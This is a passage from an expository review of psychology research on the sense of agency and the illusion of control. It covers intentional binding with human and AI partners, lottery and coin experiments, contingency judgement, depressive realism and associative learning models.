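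A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour up to 1.25 seconds later. Participants reproduced this interval by holding down the space bar, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The analysis included 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second. In the second experiment, Le and colleagues added blocks in which Bobby observed the player but could not act.

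| Condition | Rating of control | Reproduced interval ÷ actual interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, only watching | 32.1 | 1.10 |
| Experiment 1, alone | 68.7 | 0.98 |
| Experiment 1, with Bobby | 63.5 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2, alone | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Experiment 2, Bobby observing | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Experiment 2, with Bobby | 62.0 | 0.84 |

A lower ratio means more binding. With a partner who could act, people felt less in control but showed more binding. The evidence for the fall in control ratings is strong, but the evidence for the rise in binding is much weaker. Even with both experiments combined, the data were only about three times as likely if binding differed as if it did not. Le and colleagues also suggest that binding grows only when the partner can act, but when Bobby only observed, binding was between the levels in the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from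 either.

By the counterfactual test, people had less control with Bobby than alone. A player who did nothing when alone was certain to lose the most points, but with Bobby, he might stop the circle for her. Her press therefore made less difference to the outcome, and a somewhat lower rating was reasonable. Le and colleagues instead describe people's ability to act as the same with and without Bobby, which would make the lower ratings a distortion.

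The rating of 32 from people who only watched is harder to defend. They could not affect the circle, so an accurate rating would have been at the bottom of the scale. Perhaps they felt some control because the circle always stopped in time and turned green, or some avoided the end of the slider. Either way, a rating of 63 does not mean 63 percent of full control. When Bobby joined in the first experiment, ratings fell by about a seventh of the difference between playing alone and watching.

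Le and colleagues based their task on studies by Beyer and colleagues, whose participants reported less control over stopping a rolling ball when they believed another person could stop it too. Ciardo and colleagues found the same effect with a physical robot that could stop an inflating balloon before it burst. When a mechanical pump replaced the robot, ratings of control did not fall. If the pump could intervene as often as the robot, people had equally little actual control with both, so the difference must have come from how they thought of the partner. These results suggest that ratings fall only when the partner seems to act on purpose. Yet in the first experiment with Bobby, people who were more inclined to see human qualities in machines did not give lower ratings of control.

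Other experiments have found less binding with a computer partner, or no change. In 2011, Obhi and Hall had two people rest their fingers on the same space bar. When one began to press, the other joined in, and a tone followed. Both people showed binding regardless of who started, but only the one who started reported being responsible. With a computer partner, Obhi and Hall did not find the same binding, although people still said they had caused the tone when the experimenters told them they had.

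Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, physically connected people to their partners. Each participant held a motorised arm that moved a cursor onto one of two virtual buttons, and pressing a button caused a tone. In the shared conditions, the cursor stayed midway between the two partners' positions, and the motors pulled each person's hand towards it. The computer partner picked a button at random and never changed its target, so it more or less dragged the person's hand through the press.

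On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated their agency at 2.57 alone, 0.24 with a human partner and −2.24 with the computer. Yet their estimates of the time before the tone did not differ significantly, averaging 495, 518 and 488 milliseconds. In the human pairs, people who felt they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own when alone, than people who did not. People whose movements tended to lead their partner's also gave shorter estimates. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the movement and its effect. But they reminded participants of the true delays before nearly every block, which may have kept the estimates close to those delays in all three conditions.

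### Why ratings and binding disagree

Didion et al. and Le et al. both explain the disagreement by distinguishing the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. Le et al. also suggest two reasons why binding might increase with a partner. The first is that people playing with Bobby could leave the circle to him, so pressing was more of a choice than when they played alone, and earlier studies had found more binding when people had more options. The second is that the brain may mark its own actions more strongly when it has to tell them apart from a partner's.

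These explanations are possible, but the distinction alone doesn't predict which measure will be higher. Commanders gave high ratings but showed no extra binding, while people playing with Bobby gave lower ratings but showed more binding.

Sometimes the measures disagree because they are about different things, which could happen even if each measured agency perfectly. In Caspar and colleagues' first experiment, commanders estimated the interval after the agent's press but rated their own responsibility for the session. In the ghost game, people estimated the timing of the computer's command and its effect, but judged what they had caused themselves.

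Partners may also change how people perceive time for reasons unrelated to agency. When people played with Bobby, the pitch of the tone showed who had stopped the circle, so they may have listened to it more closely than when they played alone. *The time course of temporal binding* reports more binding in social than in nonsocial interactions and suggests that social contact affects the internal clock. Le and colleagues considered whether thinking about Bobby added to people's mental load, but mental load weakened binding in Howard and colleagues' experiment.

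The ratings also have problems. Commanders may have wanted to seem responsible, though this explains little about ratings of who stopped a circle. More generally, people can use what they know about a task's rules to answer questions about control. This knowledge helped in the ghost game, where the rules were simple, but people who only watched the circle still claimed some control.

### From a key press to a long assignment

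In the ghost game, pressing an arrow key fixed the outcome that mattered, while pressing the space bar left it to the computer. A long assignment to an AI agent usually fixes some outcomes and leaves others to the agent. If the result with the ghost carries over, someone who asks an agent to book a week in Lisbon will judge that she caused the choice of city but be less inclined to say she caused the choice of hotel. Didion and colleagues warn that they cannot show their findings apply to personal agents or to tasks with serious consequences.

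The tasks differ in how much people can learn about their own influence. In the ghost game, players saw dozens of times that the left arrow sent the ghost left and that the space bar sent it either way. A person who delegates a week's travel arrangements to an agent sees only one result, so she has much less evidence for judging her influence. The agent also makes many connected choices, whereas the computer in the ghost game chose at most between left and right.

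Binding is of little use for studying such assignments. Caspar and colleagues left it out of their brain-scanning study because the shocks came up to six seconds after the key press, and earlier work had found that differences in agency no longer measurably affect time estimates after about four seconds. An agent may take hours to finish its work. Researchers could still measure binding between the user's request and the agent's acknowledgement, but that would show little about the user's sense of agency over the booking.

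Supervising an agent is closer to playing with Bobby in Le and colleagues' study, since either the user or the machine may deal with a problem. The results suggest that users will feel somewhat less in control than if they worked alone, even over the problems they deal with themselves. But after every trial, the players saw on a screen whether they or Bobby had stopped the circle. Someone who edits a document with an agent may have to work out which changes were hers.

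## Why do people feel control over chance outcomes?

Mistaken feelings of control are easier to identify in a lottery than in a task shared with an AI agent. Every lottery ticket is equally likely to win, so a player who thinks she can improve her odds by picking the right one is wrong. Psychologists have therefore used lotteries, dice and coins to study these feelings.

In a game of chance, the counterfactual test of control should be whether a different action would have changed the probability of the outcome, not just the outcome itself. Someone who loses with ticket 12 might have won with ticket 30, so in one sense her choice did make a difference. But she had no way to find the winning ticket, and her chance of winning was the same whichever she took.

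### Langer's lottery

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) reported six studies of people playing games of chance. In the best known, she sold lottery tickets at $1 each to 53 office workers, with the whole $53 going to the winner. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the other 26 received cards matched to the choosers' picks. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked the workers how much they would sell their tickets for. Choosers asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

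Langer explained this as a habit carried over from tasks of skill, where it helps to choose carefully, know the materials, practise and face a weak opponent. When a game of chance has the same features, people become more confident than the odds justify. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, compare the lottery with shopping. Someone who picks her own tomatoes can get better ones than the seller would have handed her, and Langer's participants who chose their own lottery tickets acted as if the same were true of tickets.

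The other studies tested more cues of skill. People cut cards against a confident or a nervous opponent, received familiar or unfamiliar tickets, and played a new game with or without practice. In the last study, some people learned the three digits of their lottery number one at a time over several days, and others learned them all at once. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) reports that 64 percent of those who learned the digits gradually turned down a swap for a ticket in a lottery with better odds, compared with 32 percent of those who learned them all at once. All six studies supported Langer's prediction.

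### What a refusal to sell can mean

Langer defined the illusion of control as expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant. Researchers have since used the term for at least three different things, and a person can have one without the others.

| | What a ticket holder might think | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raised expectation of success | "My ticket is more likely to win than the others" | Confidence ratings, probability estimates, bets |
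| Preference for one's own ticket | "I would rather keep this one" | Asking prices, refusals to swap |
| Belief in influence | "I improved my chances by choosing well" | Questions about control or skill |

Strictly speaking, people have an illusion of control only if they believe they can influence a chance outcome. Someone who thinks it is her lucky day expects to win without believing that she has any influence, and someone else may keep a lottery ticket because she likes the picture on it.

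The prices in Langer's lottery are hard to explain by people's expectations of winning alone. A ticket with a 1 in 53 chance of winning $53 is worth $1 on average. Workers who had chosen their tickets asked for an average of $8.67, which would equal their expected winnings only if they had about a 16 percent chance of winning. It seems unlikely that the average chooser believed this. Even the workers who had not chosen their tickets asked for nearly twice what they were worth.

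Bar-Hillel and Neter tested whether people keep their lottery tickets because they think their own are more likely to win. They gave numbered tickets to 61 engineering students, who did not choose their numbers, and offered an expensive chocolate truffle to anyone who would swap with a classmate. Thirty-six refused. Only 5 of the 36 thought their own ticket was more likely to win, and 4 thought it was less likely. When Bar-Hillel and Neter handed out pens instead of tickets, over 90 percent of students agreed to swap.

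Their explanation is that people expect to regret swapping tickets. In two further experiments, they varied whether students would find out that a ticket they had given up had won. In one condition, the experimenters took the old ticket out of the draw so that it could not win, and more than half of the students still refused to swap. Willingness to swap did not depend consistently on what students would find out. If regret is the reason, students must dread having swapped and lost, whatever happens to the old ticket.

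This explains why people hold on to a ticket, but not why choosers in Langer's study asked for over four times as much as the others. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest two reasons that involve no illusion. Choosers may have picked a footballer they liked, and people expect to feel more regret about giving up something they chose.

### Early wins

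Also in 1975, Langer and Roth asked people to guess the results of 30 coin tosses. They arranged the results so that everyone guessed right exactly 15 times, but the order differed between three groups. One group guessed right on seven of the first eight tosses, another on two of the first eight, and the third had its correct guesses spread evenly. People in the group with early wins rated their own ability to predict tosses higher than people in the other groups rated theirs.

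Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people and an animated coin. People with early wins remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses in the 30 tosses than people who started badly, and expected about 6 more in the next 100. They also rated their ability to predict such outcomes 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Only the difference in remembered successes met the statistical threshold, which Eben and colleagues had made strict because they were comparing answers to five questions. Both groups expected practice to help them equally. The order of wins explained at most 4 percent of the variation in any answer, compared with up to 14 percent in the original study.

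The clearest result is therefore a memory error. People who start well seem to remember more successes than they had, and it would be natural for them to expect more in future. Participants were not asked whether they had influenced the coin, and people can believe they are good at predicting tosses without thinking they affect them. Eben and colleagues accept that none of their questions measures the illusion of control exactly.

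### How large is the effect?

*Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), a meta-analysis by Stefan and David, found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a condition meant to produce the illusion would score higher than about 73 percent of people in the comparison condition.

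The average effect of 0.62 does not show that people believe they influence chance, because some of the experiments may have raised only their confidence in winning. Most research on the illusion relies on ratings, some of confidence in winning and others of perceived control. Stefan and David combined experiments based on different conceptions of the illusion, and they warn that such varied measures may reflect different phenomena.

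The average will also be too high if researchers published their successes but not their failures. Kühberger and colleagues suspected this in 1995, after failing in four experiments to reproduce Langer's ticket-choice effect. They allowed that the effect might exist but be highly volatile, as the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in his blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). Clark and Wohl add that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to find Langer's effects with coins and dice, even among regular gamblers. Stefan and David estimated the effect of early wins at 0.89, from four studies with 312 people in all. Eben and colleagues tested nearly as many people in a single experiment, and their largest difference between groups was 0.49.

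### Does choosing cause the illusion?

Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm that choice produces an illusion of control. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and registered their plans in advance. In the first seven, people played small lotteries with numbers or colours that they either chose or received at random. Choosers did not feel more likely to win, and they did not bet more money. In one experiment, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50 on their number. In two experiments with chocolates of unknown flavour, choosers did not expect to enjoy theirs more.

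The measures could have been too crude to detect an illusion, so the next two experiments compared useless choices with useful ones. When each of the six numbers in a lottery had a 35 percent chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 percent and people knew this, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20, so people did respond to choice when it gave them a real advantage.

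Four further experiments did find a difference. A $1 prize was in one of two, three or four identical boxes, and people estimated the probability that their box held it. People who chose their box gave estimates 2 to 3.5 percentage points higher than people whose box the computer picked. Klusowski and colleagues suggest this happened because some people already favoured one box before they chose.

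People who choose a box can give a higher average estimate of their chance of winning than people who are assigned one, even if choosing changes nobody's beliefs. Suppose 100 people see three boxes, one of which wins. Eighty think the boxes are equally likely to win, and the other 20 think the middle box has a 50 percent chance and the outer ones 25 percent each. If everyone chooses, those 20 take the middle box, and the average estimate for a person's own box is 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 36.7 percent. If a computer assigns the boxes, only about a third of the 20 get the middle one, and the average is 33.3 percent. In the experiments, 76 to 85 percent of people said their box was exactly as likely to win as chance implies, so a minority produced the whole difference.

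The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some people for estimates before they had a box. About 30 percent already thought the boxes were unequal, despite instructions that they were equal. People did not give their favourite box a higher probability after choosing it, which they should have done if choosing creates an illusion. In the final experiment, the average estimate for the favourite was 38.0 percent before any selection, 37.3 percent after a choice and 40.6 percent after a random assignment.

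In these two experiments, however, choosers rated their own box at most 1 point higher than non-choosers did, so there was little difference to explain. Monson, James and colleagues repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people (*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, 2024). They found that 22.0 percent of people thought the boxes were unequal after choosing one, compared with 22.2 percent after being randomly assigned one and 20.7 percent before either. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of choice by about 50 to 1 in the first comparison and 22 to 1 in the second. People who believed in fate, horoscopes or lucky numbers were much more likely to think the boxes were unequal, as were gamblers with more symptoms of problem gambling.

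Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues have attacked a straw man. They point out that real lottery players choose birthdays and other special numbers, and suggest that choice may amplify an almost magical belief that there is more to the game than chance. If it did, such beliefs should have been stronger or more common in Klusowski and colleagues' experiments after people chose a box. But the boxes were identical, and choice may still amplify these beliefs when the numbers mean something to the player. Wohl and Enzle's *The Deployment of Personal Luck* found that choice made people feel luckier and more likely to win, but it had only 50 participants.

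The experiments with boxes also did not test Langer's other cues, so familiarity, competition or physical involvement might still produce an illusion of control. Filippin and Crosetto's *Click’n’Roll* let some people take control of how a gamble was resolved and found no sign of the illusion. However, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016), in *Let me take the wheel*, cite a study of craps players in a casino, who placed higher bets when they threw the dice themselves.

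### Paying to turn a wheel

People lose little by betting more or answering confidently, even if they don't quite believe they have control. Tobias-Webb and colleagues argue that evidence of an illusion is more convincing when people accept a disadvantage for the sake of control. They had 78 Cambridge students look for an ace among 13 cards placed face down in a circle. A white segment covered some of the cards and a red segment covered others. Students won £1 if the ace was under white and lost £1 if it was under red. They could rotate the segments for free on some trials, for 10 pence on others, and not at all on the rest. Rotating the segments didn't improve their chances, because nobody knew where the ace was.

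Students paid to rotate on 19 percent of the trials where they could. About a third never paid, and another third paid at least five times. Their confidence in winning was about 3.5 points higher out of 100 when they paid to rotate than when they had no control. A rotation would be worth 10 pence only if it made winning £1 more likely, or losing £1 less likely, by a total of 10 percentage points. If the confidence ratings are roughly like probabilities, a higher expectation of winning does not fully explain why students paid. Some may have paid because they preferred to do something rather than nothing.

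In another task, the students pressed a key to try to light a bulb, then rated their control over it. The key had no effect, yet their ratings averaged 25 out of 100 and were higher when the bulb lit up often. Students who claimed more control over the bulb paid for more rotations (correlation 0.34). The rise in students' confidence when they rotated the segments was unrelated to their control ratings for the bulb (0.07) and only weakly, if at all, related to paying (0.17). Intentional binding was unrelated to all three measures. People's belief in their influence and their expectation of success therefore seem to vary independently, although the confidence measure may have been too noisy to reveal a connection.

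In Sloof and von Siemens's *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, people could pay to keep the right to choose between two tasks, although keeping it gave them no advantage. People paid more if they wrongly thought this right would help them get the task they preferred.

Experienced gamblers sometimes state such beliefs openly. Ladouceur's team asked them to think aloud while playing a slot machine or roulette, and classified most of what they said about the game as irrational or erroneous. The statements suggest that gamblers confuse skill with chance, but a player who talks to a slot machine may be expressing hope more than belief.

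### Intention and connection

In 1998, the psychologist Suzanne Thompson and her colleagues proposed that people judge control by a simple rule, the control heuristic. Under this rule, people judge that they controlled an outcome if they intended it and can see a connection between it and their action. The outcome may seem connected because it followed soon after the action, resembled what they were trying to do, or has often occurred together with the action. The rule usually works, since people with control tend to get what they intend, but it fails when a wanted outcome follows an action by chance.

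The same rule can make people underestimate their control. A gardener whose pruning leads to a good crop a year later may see little connection between the two. A driver who brakes clumsily and stalls the car may say she had no control because she did not intend to stall, even though she controlled what happened.

The heuristic resembles Wegner and Wheatley's conditions for feeling that one willed an action, but it concerns how much control people think they had over the outcome.

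The control heuristic helps reconcile some of the evidence. In Klusowski's lotteries, people gave ratings or placed bets before learning the result, so they had not yet seen a win follow their choice. People who win early in a coin game have seen this, and their opinion of their ability rises. If the heuristic is right, choosers might claim more control than non-choosers after they win, even though they feel no more confident beforehand. An experiment could test this by asking winners and losers, after a single draw, how much their choice influenced the result. It would have to ask about influence and luck separately, because winners may credit themselves with both.

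### Errors in both directions

People have no control over the outcome of a game of chance, so experiments that use these games can show people overestimating their control but never underestimating it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) argue in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* that researchers concluded people generally exaggerate their control because they had studied only situations like these.

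Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes an experiment in which Gino and colleagues asked people to click a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0 or 15 percent of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85 percent of the time, and were accurate when it always worked. Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly and have no general tendency to exaggerate it.

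A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose people combine what they observe with a prior guess that they have a middling amount of control:

estimated control = 0.6 × actual control + 0.4 × 50.

They would then estimate 29 percent control when they have 15 percent, and 71 percent when they have 85 percent. The weights are illustrative, and the formula wrongly predicts an estimate of 80 percent for someone with complete control. People may find complete control easier to recognise because their action never fails.

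This evidence warrants caution. In 2023, Harvard University put Francesca Gino on leave and asked journals to retract four of her other articles over concerns about data tampering, according to Many Co-Authors, a project by researchers who had worked with her. She has denied wrongdoing. Her co-author Don Moore states on the project's page about *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* that she handled all the paper's data files. He also reports that a direct replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the original results. Separately, Thompson and her colleagues argued in 1998 that people sometimes underestimate their control.

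If people err in both directions, a control rating of 30 from someone with no control need not reflect a belief in magic or skill. The same may be true of the people who claimed some control over Le, Burke and Bayliss's circle while only watching it. Ratings would also understate differences in control. By the formula above, a 70-point fall in actual control, from 85 to 15 percent, would lower the estimate by only 42 points.

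## How do people judge whether their own action made a difference?

A player can learn almost nothing about her influence from a single lottery draw. Someone who can press a button many times can learn more by comparing how often a light comes on when she presses with how often it comes on when she doesn't. In experiments of this kind, people are fairly good at noticing influence they have, but they often report influence where there is none, especially when the outcome is common and they act often.

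### Acting, not acting and ΔP

Every trial in such an experiment falls into one of four cells, and the letters stand for the number of trials in each.

| | The light comes on | The light stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **She presses** | a | b |
| **She does not press** | c | d |

The contingency, written ΔP, is the probability of the outcome when she acts minus its probability when she doesn't:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

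It is 1 if the light comes on whenever she presses and never otherwise, and negative if pressing keeps the light off.

Suppose she presses on 20 trials and holds back on 20. In one session the light comes on 5 times in each set, so ΔP = 5/20 − 5/20 = 0. In another it comes on 15 times in each set, so ΔP = 15/20 − 15/20 = 0. Pressing makes no difference in either session, yet people report more control in the second. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports this pattern in its summary of earlier experiments. Psychologists call it the outcome-density effect. The Cambridge students showed the same effect when they claimed more control over a bulb that lit up often.

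People judge causes much more accurately when a causal relationship exists. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024), they reliably tell causes that produce an outcome from causes that prevent it, and strong effects from weak ones.

ΔP equals a person's actual control only if the occasions when she acts are otherwise like those when she doesn't. Someone who takes a painkiller only for her worst headaches may recover less often with the pill than without it, even if the pill helps every time. An experimenter can rule out such differences in the laboratory by fixing in advance when the light will come on.

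### Sadder but wiser?

In classic experiments from 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students press or not press a button, watch whether a green light came on, and then say how much control they had over it. To test the theory that depressed people underestimate their influence, they compared students who reported symptoms of depression with those who did not. The depressed students were surprisingly accurate. The others overestimated their control over a light they did not control when it came on often or when they wanted it to come on, and underestimated their control when they did control an outcome they did not want.

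This became known as depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see their lack of control more clearly because they don't have a comforting bias. The idea spread to textbooks and popular culture, and other researchers replicated the finding with different tasks.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, retested whether depressed people judge their control more accurately, in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, each person had 40 rounds in which to press or not press. Some had no control over a light, which came on a quarter of the time for one group and three-quarters of the time for another. The rest had some real control. Depressive symptoms did not go with greater accuracy in either sample. Among the online workers, those with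 more symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the original result.

Alloy disputes that this undermines her work. In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she objects that the new team repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest results, and that they measured depression before the day of the task, so moods could have changed. They also repeatedly asked people during the task how likely the light was to come on if they pressed. Her most serious point is that the nondepressed participants showed no illusion of control. If nobody overestimates their control, there is no such error for depressed people to avoid, and the comparison is weak evidence about who is more realistic. The repeated questions may have prevented the illusion by making everyone keep track of the probabilities.

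The effect already looked weak, however. Jordan News also mentions a 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies, which found a small overall effect that depended on the method. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found an illusion of control in the comparison group, and patients with more depressive symptoms were just as swayed by frequent outcomes.

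The pauses between trials may explain some of the original pattern. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments by Msetfi and colleagues in which nondepressed people overestimated their control only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. During a pause nobody can press and no light comes on. If a person counts pauses as occasions when she did not press, they all go into cell d. Take the session with 15 lights in each set of 20, and add 40 pauses:

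ΔP = 15/20 − 15/60 = 0.50

With 5 lights in each set, the same 40 pauses give a difference of only 5/20 − 5/60 ≈ 0.17. Counting pauses therefore produces an illusion of control and an outcome-density effect even when the arithmetic is correct.

*Accounting for individual differences* concludes that the nondepressed people were right to say they had control. That goes too far, because pressing on any given trial made no difference to whether the light came on. Over the whole session, the light came on more often after a press than at other times, but only because neither a press nor the light was possible during the pauses between trials.

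### Acting often

People also tend to think a cause is more effective when it is present more often. When the cause is their own action, they partly control how often it is present. In *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) proposed that differences in how often people act account for depressive realism, because depressed people press less and so see fewer coincidences between a press and the light.

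In a task used by Blanco and colleagues, a flash on the screen stopped and the participant could press the space bar to bring it back. According to the instructions, it would return after one second if she succeeded and after five if she failed. In fact, a fixed schedule brought it back quickly on 38 of 50 trials, whatever she did. The 49 students in the first study rated their control at 37 out of 100 on average, and half pressed on at least 88 percent of the trials. Students with more depressive symptoms pressed less, and students who pressed less claimed less control. Once Blanco and colleagues took pressing into account, depressive symptoms no longer predicted the ratings.

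A correlation like this could also arise because people who believe they are bringing back the flash keep pressing. Blanco and colleagues therefore tried to change how often people pressed. They told some of 198 internet users to press often, and others to press on only half of the trials to find out whether they had any control.

| Instruction | Share of trials with a press | Average rating of control (0–100) |
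|---|---|---|
| Press often | 65 percent | 30.5 |
| Press on half the trials | 48 percent | 26.1 |

Across all participants, those who pressed more often gave higher ratings, and Blanco and colleagues conclude that frequent action strengthens the illusion. But they randomly assigned only the instructions, and the two groups' ratings differed by 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.4. If the effect of pressing on ratings explained the whole correlation, the instructions should have changed the ratings by roughly 6 points. The result is compatible with that and also with no effect. Depressive symptoms did not predict the ratings in this larger study. Blanco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the instructions had removed the link between mood and pressing, but we would equally expect it if depressive realism does not exist.

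Someone who always acts cannot calculate ΔP at all, because the bottom row of her table is empty and c + d = 0. For example, a driver who never relaxes her grip in a car with lane-keeping assistance knows only that the car stays in its lane while she is steering.

### Outcomes that come in degrees

A light is either on or off, but a cold improves by degrees, so a patient has to decide what counts as recovery. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, tested whether the outcome-density effect still occurs when outcomes vary by degree. Participants judged a fictitious drug, Cloveritol, which had no effect, after seeing 50 patients who took it and 50 who did not. For each patient, they predicted the improvement on a scale from 0 to 100 and then saw the actual figure.

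In the first experiment, with 112 people, the improvement was always either about 20 or about 80. People rated the drug's effectiveness at 4.7 out of 10 when 80 percent of patients did well, and at 3.1 when only 20 percent did. It made no difference whether the figures were exactly 20 and 80 or scattered around them. In the second experiment, with 56 people, improvements ranged from 1 to 99, so many patients were neither clearly better nor clearly ill. The rating scale now ran from −100 (the drug makes recovery worse) to 100, and ratings averaged 34 when large improvements were common and 17 when they were rare.

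A rating scale that starts at zero can make a useless drug appear to work. If people guess slightly too high and slightly too low equally often, the scale records only the high guesses, so the average comes out positive. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023) criticizes much earlier work for this reason. The averages in the second experiment were positive even on a scale that extended below zero, so the scale cannot be the whole explanation. Most ratings of control, including those of Blanco and colleagues, still start at zero.

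### Doctors with a mistaken AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied what happens when people see an AI system's prediction of where an action will work before they act. The participants were recruited online and said they were practising physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but these labels were unrelated to the drug's actual effect. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and saw at once whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug for each type of patient from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

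In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they were treated, so the drug had no effect.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated | 100 × ΔP | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, high sensitivity | 89 percent | 50 | 69.5 |
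| Working drug, low sensitivity | 56 percent | 50 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78 percent | 0 | 67.6 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37 percent | 0 | 47.2 |

Vinas and colleagues stress that the physicians believed the labels despite the evidence. Between the two experiments, the drug's real effect fell from 50 points to nothing, but the ratings fell by only 2 to 4. The physicians seem to have paid hardly any attention to the untreated patients, even though they left an average of about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and most of those got better.

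Some participants may have thought a drug was "effective" if most people who took it recovered. The ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70, and 70% of treated patients recovered in both experiments. But this interpretation can't explain why ratings were lower for the other patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

It is less clear how much the AI contributed to this result. Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that received the labels from a person, and they found the same pattern in 2025 when they ran the task with ordinary internet users without describing the classification as AI-generated. Physicians who thought the AI was more reliable also did not follow its labels more closely. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels may have been sensible, since the disease and the drug were invented and the physicians had no other expert opinion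 to use. That would justify treating more of the patients labelled as sensitive, but it is a weaker reason for still thinking the drug worked after 60 patients.

### Counting some cells more than others

The simplest explanation is that people give the four cells unequal weight, and give the most to cell a, the trials where they acted and got what they wanted. Suppose a participant works out ΔP correctly but then adds one point out of 100 for every trial in cell a. She reports 5 points of control in the session with 5 lights in each set of 20, and 15 points in the session with 15. If she presses on 32 of 40 trials and the light comes on three-quarters of the time, cell a holds 24 trials and she reports 24 points. This one small bias would produce both the outcome-density effect and the effect of acting often.

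This account describes the error more than it explains it, because it leaves the source of the weights unexplained and researchers can choose them to fit the data. It also assumes that people sort what they see into four cells. Chow and colleagues doubt that people need to do this, because the illusion was much the same when improvements were hard to classify as good or bad.

### Learning one trial at a time

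The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn associations, needs no cells. The learner keeps a running strength V for each cue that might predict the outcome. In the button task there are two cues, the press and the context, meaning everything that is present on every trial whether she presses or not. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

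change in V = learning rate × (outcome − total V of the cues present),

where the outcome is 1 if the light came on and 0 if it did not.

In this example, the learning rate is 0.2 and a person presses on every other trial, starting with the first. The light comes on 75 percent of the time whether or not the person presses, so the average outcome on each trial across many such people is 0.75.

- Trial 1, press: nothing predicts the light yet, so press and context each gain 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.
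- Trial 2, no press: only the context is present. It gains 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.12 and reaches 0.27.
- Trial 3, press: the two cues together predict 0.15 + 0.27 = 0.42, so each gains 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.42) ≈ 0.07. The press is now at 0.22.

At first, the learner credits both the press and the context for lights that would have come on anyway. Meanwhile, on trials without a press, she learns that the context alone predicts the light. Soon the combined prediction from press and context exceeds 0.75, and from then on each press weakens the learned link between pressing and the light.

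| After trial | Strength of the press, light on 75 percent of the time | Strength of the press, light on 25 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 100 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

The illusion is three times as strong when the light is frequent, but it fades over trials. It fades more slowly in people who act often, because they have fewer trials without a press in which to learn about the context. If the same learner presses on four out of five trials, the press still has a strength of 0.18 after 40 trials, compared with 0.07 when it presses less often. Blanco and colleagues note that many versions of the model also assume faster learning on trials with a response, which would strengthen the illusion further.

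On this account, an illusion of control is temporary, and people who report one would lose it with more experience. Chow and colleagues' participants still rated the drug Cloveritol as helpful after 100 patients, but this does not refute the model, because a lower learning rate would make its illusion last that long. The participants' predictions are harder for the model to explain. They expected somewhat more improvement with the drug than without it, as the rule implies. When good outcomes were common, their ratings of the drug's effectiveness were clearly higher, but the gap between their predictions was not reliably larger. If both answers depended on a single associative strength, frequent recoveries should have increased both the ratings and the gap. People may learn roughly as the model describes, but something else may affect their answers when they are asked to judge whether the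 drug works.

### Causal power

Patricia Cheng's theory of causal power, from 1997, starts from a weakness of ΔP. An action can only bring about an outcome on occasions when the outcome would not have happened anyway. If 80 percent of patients recover without a drug and 90 percent with it, ΔP is only 0.10, but the drug has cured half of the patients it could have cured. Cheng's formula for a cause that produces an outcome therefore divides by the room that was left:

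causal power = ΔP / (1 − probability of the outcome without the action)

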